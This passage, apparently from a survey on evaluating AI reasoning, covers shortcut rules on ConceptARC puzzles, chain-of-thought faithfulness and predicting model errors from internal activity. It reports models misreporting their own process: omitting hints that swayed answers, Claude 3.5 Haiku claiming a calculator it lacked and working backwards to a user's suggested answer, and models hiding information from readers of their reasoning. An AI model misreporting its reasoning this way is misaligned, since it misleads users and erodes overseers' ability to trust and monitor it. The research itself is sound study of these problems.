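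The Santa Fe study used puzzles similar to, but simpler than, those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure human-like abstract reasoning. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver has to infer the rule for the transformation and apply it to a new grid.

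An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of ARC puzzles, and many people took this as progress towards general intelligence. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models use the concepts that the puzzles are meant to test. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles designed to be easy for people and built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different".

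Beger and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on puzzles presented either as images of the grids or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. Nearly all ARC tests use the text format. The models had to give the finished grid and a rule in words. Human participants in an earlier study had seen the puzzles as images. The table shows the percentage of correct grids, and the models' results are for a medium amount of reasoning.

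| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Humans | – | – | 73.0 | – |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people on text and far less accurate on images. The researchers then sorted the stated rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. Four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on average.

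In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number standing for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the least frequent numbers, or the only one if there was just one. This rule gave the right answer, so the grid was marked correct even though Claude's rule was not the intended one.

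When the models received the puzzles as text and could use Python, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for humans. Rules that use the numbers standing for colours are shortcuts, because those numbers are arbitrary labels. Renumbering the colours leaves the intended puzzle unchanged but can break such a rule.

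The comparison with humans is less certain than these percentages make it look. The researchers could not classify the rules behind about 19% of the humans' correct answers, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The humans also saw colours rather than digits, so they could not sort the colours by number. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would use similar shortcuts.

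The same caution applies to the wording of the rules. Humans more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and values. This may show that the models missed the intended ideas, but it could also reflect the input format, since a solver given rows of digits would naturally describe them that way.

On images, accuracy underestimated how often the models found the intended rule, whereas on text it overestimated this. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could describe the right transformation and still fail to draw the result.

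### Is the stated rule the rule used?

All of these conclusions depend on the stated rules. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid that came with it in more than 90% of the cases they examined. They treat this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for how the models solved the puzzles.

When several rules produce the same grid, a match between a model's stated rule and its answer is weak evidence that it used that rule. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by the school method, which gives the right answer, but the attribution graph showed a different process. In the puzzle about the middle colour, a model could have used either the intended or the unintended rule, stated the other, and still given the same answer. Other experiments have shown directly that models can give false reasons for their answers.

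A match between the stated rule and the grid is more informative when the grid is wrong in exactly the way the rule predicts, because the intended rule would have produced a different grid. A model that has learned to imitate human explanations could easily state the intended rule without having used it, but it is less likely to invent a strange procedure that sorts colours by number. The stated rules may therefore be better evidence of shortcuts than of the intended ideas, in which case the study could have missed some shortcuts.

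A rule from a single attempt is also weak evidence of how the model will approach the same puzzle next time. Beger and colleagues gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times. The overall proportions of intended, unintended and incorrect rules stayed stable, but a model's rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

A tester can avoid relying on the stated rule by changing the input so that different rules give different answers, as Pfungst did with Hans. In preliminary experiments on ARC and its successor, Beger and colleagues found signs that models had overfitted to the usual number code for colours. A tester can also try the same rule on many grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, so that a rule relying on an accidental feature of one grid is likely to fail on another.

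The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the grids correctly, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that found the right rule for 63% of the puzzles and applied it without error would have solved all ten grids in each of those puzzles. Solving one grid was therefore a poor sign that a model could apply the intended rule consistently.

A model that solves only some of the grids may have found a rule that agrees with the intended one on only those grids, or it may have found the intended rule and made mistakes in applying it. The same ambiguity arises in the Tower of Hanoi, and the number of correct answers cannot resolve it. The pattern of errors may help, since a wrong rule should fail in the same way whenever a grid has a certain feature, while mistakes in applying the right rule should be less regular.

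Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity, which was possible because anyone can download these models. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity even when their rules and scenes differed considerably. The activity was much less closely tied to the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside". The scores would not have revealed this pattern but, as with a probe, finding it does not show that the models use it to solve the puzzles.

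## Whether a written chain of thought shows how the answer was reached

Beger and colleagues could only assume that the rules the models wrote were the rules they used. Reasoning models often write pages of text before a single answer, and people disagree about what this text is. Subbarao Kambhampati calls it "mumblings", while Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model behind OpenAI's 2026 proof "is reasoning like a human would". Bubeck also said that anyone can look at the chain of thought behind the proof, but OpenAI released a rewritten summary that two human experts produced with another of the company's models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought.

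A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly reports how the model reached its answer. This is separate from whether its content helped produce the answer. Someone who adds two numbers in their head and then writes down each step has given a faithful report that played no part in the answer. A manager who uses a written comparison to decide between two job candidates, but leaves out that a friend recommended one of them, has written something that shaped the decision without fully explaining it. Researchers have tested models for both properties.

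### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote in three short calculations with its internal activity. In one calculation, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as its text implied, so this part of the chain of thought was faithful.

In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing. The researchers call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. The evidence that the model only guessed is weaker than the evidence that it didn't use a calculator, because the graphs miss part of what a model computes.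 For instance, the model may have favoured certain digits, since the cosine of a random number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

The last calculation required multiplying the same cosine by 5, but this time the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The written steps go from 0.8 to 4, but the graph shows that the model worked backwards, getting 0.8 from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The cosine is about 0.755 if the number is in radians, so 0.8 would pass a rough check even though the model never calculated it.

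The researchers tested this reading by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought then ended at the new number. In the square-root problem, the model still found that the root of 64 is 8 and, after some second-guessing, gave the right answer.

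Changing the user's suggested answer is enough to show that the cosine step depended on it, and requires no access to the model's internal activity. The graph also shows how the step depended on that answer, but not why the model used it at all. The researchers chose these somewhat artificial prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, and three prompts are too few to show how often models write chains of thought like the one for the cosine.

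### Hints that models do not mention

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes an experiment from April 2025 in which Anthropic researchers measured this on a larger scale. They gave models multiple-choice questions with one of six kinds of hint about the answer. If a hint changes a model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The result is a fraction:

acknowledgement rate = (hint-influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint) / (all hint-influenced answers)

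The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Models not trained to reason at length do worse on such tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. It also found some evidence that training with a reward model, a program that scores a model's responses, makes the descriptions less faithful.

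Young then tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds that added text to the question led the models to switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

| Content of the hint | Influenced answers whose chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
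| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and showed little relation to model size. R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's experiment. As explanations, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that R1 may have changed in the meantime, and that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, counted more responses as acknowledgements.

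The measured rate depends heavily on the judge, even when the responses are the same. Young also used a method that accepted any chain of thought containing certain key words and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. This method counted 97.3% of the chains of thought influenced by the professor hint as acknowledging it, while Claude counted 53.9%. Claude had to decide whether each chain of thought relied on the hint or only mentioned it. A chain of thought could mention the professor's belief and include a plan to work out the answer independently, yet still reach the professor's answer. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how honest any model is.

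Some of the counted switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answer, and with four options the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. In those cases, omitting the hint would not make the chain of thought less faithful.

The final answers mention the hint much less often than the chains of thought do. A rougher count based on key words found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Many users see only the answer, so they would often not know that the hint had played a part.

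These tests concern one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the answer. They do not show that the steps it contains are false or useless. The task also makes omission easy, because a model can copy a hinted letter without any intermediate steps.

### Can a chain of thought help without meaning anything?

Text with no content can sometimes help a model reach the right answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to tell whether a list of number strings contains three whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The models failed on the longer lists when they had to answer immediately, but solved the task perfectly when a row of dots came between the question and the answer.

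The dots helped because a transformer does computation at every position in the text, whatever token is there. At each dot, the model can add one pair of strings, and in the next layer it can check whether a third string completes the sum. But the models learned to do this only when some of their training examples listed the sums of all the pairs in a fixed order. They did not learn it from examples in which each step depended on the result of an earlier one, as in most human reasoning. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did no better on ordinary questions when given dots.

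Larger models no longer need special training to benefit from added dots or counting. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Adding dots or a counting sequence improved both models' accuracy on all four kinds of question. DeepSeek V3 went from 31% to 61% on chains of simple equations, but only from 21% to 24% on sums of two facts, like the one about tungsten.

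The researchers could also read much of the hidden calculation. When the model had to add two numerical facts, the first number appeared in its internal activity at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, it had often retrieved both numbers but not added them. An automatic procedure recovered between 82% and 94% of the intermediate values across the tasks.

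Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used this activity by replacing it, only at the dots, with activity from a run on the same equations with a different intermediate value. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, but changed it to the other run's answer in only 6%. The activity at the dots therefore affects the answer but doesn't fully determine it.

Dots cannot fully replace written steps. The model processes all the dots in parallel, through the same fixed number of layers, so they help only if a problem can be divided into independent parts. Pfau and colleagues point out that some problems, such as finding whether a path connects two points in a large network, need more sequential steps than this allows. A written chain of thought can supply those steps.

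Kambhampati's research group went further and trained models on steps that belonged to other problems. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* finds a route by exploring the most promising squares first, and the researchers had it record every square it considered. They trained all the models on mazes with correct routes, but gave some models the matching record for each maze and others the record from a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a valid route.

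| Mazes used in training | Records used in training | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes of another kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well in these tests as the models trained on correct records. Training on a mix of correct and swapped records gave worse results than training on either kind alone. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests this means that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the steps mean.

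Models that had learned from correct records also often found a valid route without producing a valid record. Valmeekam and colleagues gave the model trained on mazes with loops further training that rewarded it only for finding a route. Its success rate on such mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its valid routes that came with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of a model's valid routes came with a valid record.

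This is strong evidence that, on this task, a model can benefit from intermediate text whose meaning is irrelevant. It is weaker evidence about models that have learned from meaningful text. A model trained on swapped records has to find the route without using its record, which contains nothing about the maze. A model trained on correct records may rely on them, so a mistake in the record could cause it to give a wrong answer, which might explain why it sometimes did worse. The models were also small and trained only on mazes, although the researchers report broadly similar results from training an existing language model with 8 billion parameters.

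Kambhampati attributes such results to what he calls "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that he thinks a reasoning model pieces together text that resembles examples from its training, a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. The intermediate tokens make a good continuation more likely, much as muttering a few words can jog a person's memory. Related words may help even if they don't describe a line of thought. He thinks models have improved most in mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers, which makes it easy to reward whatever text led to a correct one.

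The hypothesis fits the dot and maze results, but it is too vague to rule out much. A more specific version would predict that changing a number in a chain of thought makes little difference as long as the text still looks like a solution. Several experiments have tested this.

### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step in a chain of thought affects the answer. They cut the text off after a given step, asked the model for its answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer it had originally given. Then they made small changes to the numbers in that step and measured the probability again. They repeated the comparison with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well, to see whether the step could lead the model to the answer without their support. A step's score is

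score = ½ ( |*p*₁ − *p*₂| + |*p*₃ − *p*₄| )

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and altered, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the same with the earlier steps altered. If the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.94, 0.30 and 0.28, for example, the score is 0.015.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. The decorative steps included calculations and passages in which the model checked its work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier steps. A later check was correct and would have led the model back to the right answer, but the model did not use it.

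The low-scoring steps were largely unnecessary, even as a group. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps together, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. Removing steps together matters because a single step could score low only because the chain of thought states the same thing elsewhere, so that changing one statement makes no difference.

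The deleted steps may still have been useful earlier. A failed attempt can lead a model to a better idea, and the deletion test cannot detect this because it removes the attempt but leaves the better idea in place. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that many of the steps were unnecessary even for writing the rest. They trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 of the shortened chains of thought, and its average response to new problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

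Readers of a chain of thought can't easily tell which steps affect the answer, because the steps that do and those that don't are mixed together and look alike. But in these models, between 40% and 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the words only help the model recall stored information.

### When the model needs the text

The clearest evidence that a model uses what it writes comes from problems it cannot solve in one go. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short arithmetic puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" The models had learned from three examples to write out the steps, first finding B = 5 and then A = 6. The researchers trained probes to read the values of A and B from the models' internal activity at every point in the text.

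Before Qwen2.5-7B began to write, the best probe could identify A in only 18% of the puzzles and B in about half. Once the model was writing, the figures rose to 97% and 100%, and each value became readable shortly before it appeared in the text. Eight other models gave similar results. When a puzzle included a variable that did not affect the answer, the probes never found its value reliably, so the model probably did not compute it.

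Kudo and colleagues then took activity from a run on a puzzle with different numbers and copied it into the original run. Copying it at certain steps of the chain of thought often made the model give the other puzzle's answer, while copying it at the question had little effect. The answer therefore depended on the values in the chain of thought, as it would if the model were calculating with them. Brauer and colleagues found the same timing in DeepSeek V3, where each intermediate value appeared internally just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values were spread over the row in the order the model would have computed them if it had answered immediately.

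Kudo and colleagues call these chains of thought faithful mainly because the answer depends on them. The chains also seem to report the process correctly, since the written steps match what the probes found and when they found it. But the puzzles were very simple, and the examples showed the models exactly which steps to write. A long chain of thought in ordinary language leaves a model much more freedom to write things it does not use.

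Experiments with edited chains of thought are harder to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open models had solved and interrupted each model at five points in its solution. They inserted, among other things, a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, then let the model continue eight times. For all but the smallest model, most of the eight continuations reached the right answer in nearly every case.

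The models often reacted to the content of the inserted text. After a passage about the American Civil War, one model wrote that this was "about slavery and the Civil War" while its problem was about a two-digit number. About 15% of the sentences in a chain of thought normally express doubt, but the share rose sharply after most of the edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers inserted the opening of an unrelated chain of thought early in a logic problem, the models recovered about 20 percentage points more often if the researchers also added the word "Wait".

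The recoveries show that the models respond to the content of the text, since a model that treated the words as padding would respond to false statements and true ones alike. But a model that reaches the right answer after someone has replaced a step cannot have depended on that step alone, so the recoveries also fit the finding of Zhao and colleagues that many single steps are dispensable.

When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the chain of thought while keeping its meaning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change they tested. The rewording removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Most of them wrote less and checked less. This gives some support to Kambhampati's view that the right sort of words can help independently of their meaning, although the meaning of "wait" and "let me check" is also relevant to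 what a model should do next.

The strength of the model finishing the solution mattered far more than the partial solution it started from. When a 32-billion-parameter model took over from a 1.5-billion-parameter model about a third of the way through an edited solution, it reached the right answer in 97% of cases. The small model did so in 67% of cases when it took over from the large one, and in 65% when it continued its own work.

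These results suggest that a chain of thought reveals more when the model needs it. Kudo and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a probe could predict a model's answers to some questions that it could answer from memory, such as ones about sports, before the model had written anything. The probe struggled on a logic task that required several steps. Brauer and colleagues cite a similar argument about safety by Emmons and colleagues. If a task is too hard to do without a chain of thought, a model has great difficulty hiding what it is doing from a reader, because the intermediate results have to pass through the text.

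This helps explain why models rarely acknowledged the hints in these experiments. A model can adopt an answer that a hint attributes to a professor without writing anything about it, but it cannot plan a long and complicated task without writing some of the plan down. A low acknowledgement rate on multiple-choice questions is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader would miss in such a plan.

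The argument has limits. Young cites work showing that models can hide information in a chain of thought in a form that people do not recognise, so a reader may not see an intermediate result that is in the text. Models are also likely to need a chain of thought for fewer tasks as they improve. Dots did not help the commercial models of 2023, but by 2026 they doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on chains of equations.

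### What readers infer

Even when a chain of thought shaped the answer, readers may misjudge how. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influence later ones. They took solutions to easy school mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the original had depended on the removed one.

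Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. For each question, they saw a sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick which of the four the model had needed to write it. They also saw how the sentence would have started without that earlier one. On average they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. People with a scientific education or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer. When at least half the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

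In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to choose which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the more obvious candidate, a sentence that gives the length of the sprints. When the researchers removed the correct sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

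The example also shows why the result is less damaging than it sounds. The remark influenced what the model wrote next, but there is no sign that it influenced the answer. The model could reasonably have written any of several sentences at that point, and a conversational phrase can determine which one it writes. A reader who misjudges the remark's influence can still follow the solution and confirm that James runs 540 metres a week, just as a reader could still use Claude's inaccurate account of adding 36 and 59 to check the sum.

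Participants were right 38% of the time about sentences in R1's chains of thought and 21% of the time about sentences in Qwen's. They would have done slightly better on Qwen's text by guessing, so the connections that seemed natural to them there tended to be wrong.

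## Predicting a model's errors from its internal states

Testing a model's outputs gives an error rate, but someone who has to act on a single answer needs to know whether that answer is wrong, and they usually can't check it themselves. Software can read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer, and this measure of confidence offers some guidance. Knowing the mechanism might help more, because a researcher who knows how a model reaches its right answers can check whether it reached a new answer in the same way.

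Huang and colleagues tested this idea on individual answers from a language model. Entrants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge have the harder task of predicting whether a model will also solve altered versions of an olympiad problem.

### Checking the steps behind an answer

One of the tasks used by Huang and colleagues consists of questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." They begin by stating the correct algorithm as a small causal model, which lists the quantities involved and shows which ones determine which others. For a price *q*, a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*, the answer is yes if

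*q* > *l* and *q* < *u*

The two comparisons are the intermediate steps. Each depends on two numbers from the question, and the answer depends only on the comparisons. Nothing else in the question should affect the answer, including whether the prices are in dollars or lira.

The researchers next look for the comparisons in the model's internal activity. Suppose a second question asks whether a $6 item costs between $8 and $12, so the price is below the lower bound. If this "too low" result replaced the result of the lower-bound comparison in the first question, the algorithm's answer there would change from yes to no. The researchers run the model on both questions, copy part of its activity from the second run into the first, and see whether its answer changes in the same way. An automatic procedure adjusts which part they copy until the model's answers match the algorithm's for as many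 pairs of questions as possible. A high match rate is evidence that this part carries the comparison's result.

The researchers can then examine the model's answer to a new question, such as one with a lira sign. Let *Y* be the answer, *V* the activity that carries the comparison, and *B* all the other activity, which reflects things like the currency and the wording. The quantity they want is

P(*Y* | *V*) = Σ P(*Y* | *V*, *B*) P(*B*)

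where the sum runs over the possible values of *B*. In words, this is the probability of the answer given the comparison alone, averaged over everything else that could have been going on in the model.

Huang and colleagues estimate it with a method they call *counterfactual simulation*. They copy *V* from the new run into runs on familiar questions, each of which supplies a different *B*, and check how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm implies. If it does so in 19 of 20 runs, the comparison is intact and drives the answer almost regardless of the background, so the answer to the new question is probably right. If it does so in only 11 of 20, something other than the comparison probably strongly influenced the answer to the new question, which is more likely to be wrong.

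The method can miss errors in the comparison. The researchers need to know the comparison's value to work out which answer the algorithm implies, and they sometimes infer it from the model's own answer. When they do, a model that makes the comparison wrongly but then follows it consistently will pass the check.

### When the mechanism predicts better than confidence

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: answering the price questions, completing sentences like the one about Anna and Paul, recalling facts, answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter. They understood the mechanism well for the first two tasks and only partly for the other three. For each task, they changed the inputs in two ways that should not affect the right answer but made the model less accurate.

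The paper compares counterfactual simulation with two kinds of earlier method. The confidence method uses the probabilities of the output tokens. The other method trains a probe on right and wrong answers to read the activity at a place such as the last token of the prompt, regardless of what that activity does in the model. The measure is *AUC-ROC*, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows one change for each task, with the best version of the confidence method.

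| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Sentence completion, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
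| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. This advantage would have been hard to predict from results on familiar inputs. On price questions in dollars, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.627, close to guessing, while counterfactual simulation fell to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned a pattern that correlated with correct answers in dollars but had little to do with comparing prices.

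Confidence does about as well as counterfactual simulation on some tasks. On ordinary MMLU questions it reached 0.810, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation, and it was close behind on translated factual questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that confidence works best when a task mainly requires memory and allows only a few forms of answer. They add that MMLU's questions on law, algebra and other subjects have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the causal model for them captures very little of how the language model finds the answer. Confidence also takes much less computation, because counterfactual simulation has to run the language model again for every familiar question it uses.

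The need for a causal model limits the method in another way. Anyone who can write down the algorithm for the price questions can also run it and get the right answer, without a language model or a check on one. The price questions are a good test of the method, but its practical value depends on tasks that people only partly understand. Its lead over confidence was often small on those tasks, but when the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompts for recalling facts, the method scored 0.931 and confidence scored 0.739.

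Some activity in the model's early layers strongly affected the answer but did little to predict whether the answer was right. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes this activity easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. To predict errors, researchers have to find a step that the model sometimes gets wrong.

### Would a right answer survive a rewrite?

Changing a problem can show whether a model's right answer came from memory or a shortcut. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, uses templates to vary school mathematics problems. Models became less accurate when the numbers changed or the problem included an irrelevant clause. Štefánik and colleagues apply the same idea to olympiad problems in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge.

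One of their templates is a problem about a triangle with sides *BC*, *CA* and *AB*. The solver has to find a certain length, write it as a fraction in lowest terms, and add the numerator and denominator. The template leaves the three side lengths blank and includes a short program that calculates the answer for any suitable values. If the sides are 5, 6 and 2, the length is 325/497 and the answer is 822. A model that just repeated the answer to the published version would get this one wrong.

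Anyone with such a template can simply test a model on new versions of the problem, so predicting the result from the model's internal activity would be most useful for problems without a template. Expert mathematicians need time to write templates for olympiad problems.

The competition relies less on new numbers than the template suggests. The organisers list seven kinds of rewrite. Six keep the answer the same: rewording the problem, renaming its variables, moving it to a different setting, adding irrelevant information, adding typing errors, and subtler edits by mathematicians. The seventh makes the problem impossible, so the right response is to say it has no solution. Even simple changes can matter. GPT-5.2 always solved the triangle problem in its original wording but only 60% of the time after a rewording.

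Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, a report on their entry to the competition, describe how the organisers decide whether an answer is robust. They consider only problems that the model always solves in the original form. If *a*₀ is the model's accuracy on the original and *a*ᵢ its accuracy on rewrites of kind *i*, the relevant number is the largest drop:

Δ = max(*a*₀ − *a*ᵢ)

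The answer counts as "robust" if Δ is at most 10 percentage points and as "spurious" if it is at least 25. Cases in between get no label. A model can therefore lose the "robust" label because of a single kind of rewrite, even if it handles the other six perfectly.

The probe in the organisers' first trials was right about 58% of the time, less often than the method based on confidence. Ishraq and colleagues argue that even 58% is too high, because the organisers tried every layer of the model and reported the best one. With dozens of layers to choose from, one will usually beat 50% by luck. The average accuracy over all layers was 50.1%. When the layer was chosen on data not used for scoring, accuracy was 55.2%.

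### An entry that reads difficulty

Ishraq and colleagues instead trained probes to predict how many tokens a particular reasoning model would write to solve a problem, based on a model's activity on the problem alone. They treated a long chain of thought as a sign of difficulty and predicted that answers to easier problems would be robust. They trained the probes on 497 olympiad problems without any robustness labels.

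The competition has one track for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and another that includes larger ones. On the hidden validation problems, the entry was right in 10 of 14 cases in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main one. A constant answer for each model was right in 9 and 12 cases, respectively. These differences are too small to mean much, since coin flips would get at least 10 of 14 right about 9% of the time. On 34 published cases, the difficulty probe was right 28 times, a rule based on problem length 24 times, and constant answers 18 times. But the team had used those published cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust.

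The pattern reversed on 137 labelled cases from MATH, a collection of easier competition problems. The same probe had an AUC-ROC of 0.346 there, so answers to harder problems were more likely to be robust. Ishraq and colleagues think this was largely because of how the organisers had built the set. Most of the failures on MATH came from moving a problem to a different setting, which the organisers had done to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. The probe may have measured difficulty equally well in both sets, but difficulty was related to robustness differently in each.

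The labels also may not measure what the competition intended. In all 20 pairs where Ishraq and colleagues could compare two small models on the same published problem, both models had the same label. This suggests that the labels reflect the problem more than how a particular model solved it. In the organisers' sample of olympiad problems, the impossible versions were the most common reason for a "spurious" label, although only seven problems were suitable for this analysis.

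Ishraq and colleagues then gave one of the small models contradictory versions of problems from another American competition. It did not point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Such a model may have a good method for the original problem but never check whether the premises are consistent. Calling its answer to the original problem spurious suggests that it took a shortcut, which this test cannot establish. Another of their tests hints that memory plays a role: a model pointed out contradictions in 23% of attempts on the problems most familiar to it and 39% on the least familiar. The length of the problems may explain part of this difference.

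Ishraq and colleagues used no internal evidence in their predictions about gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model and the largest in the competition. The model did not fit into the memory available during evaluation, so they gave constant answers for it. It accounted for 11 of the 21 cases in the main track. The final ranking uses another 30 to 50 problems, and Štefánik and colleagues scheduled a workshop on the competition for 11 December 2026.

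### Why internal evidence can mislead

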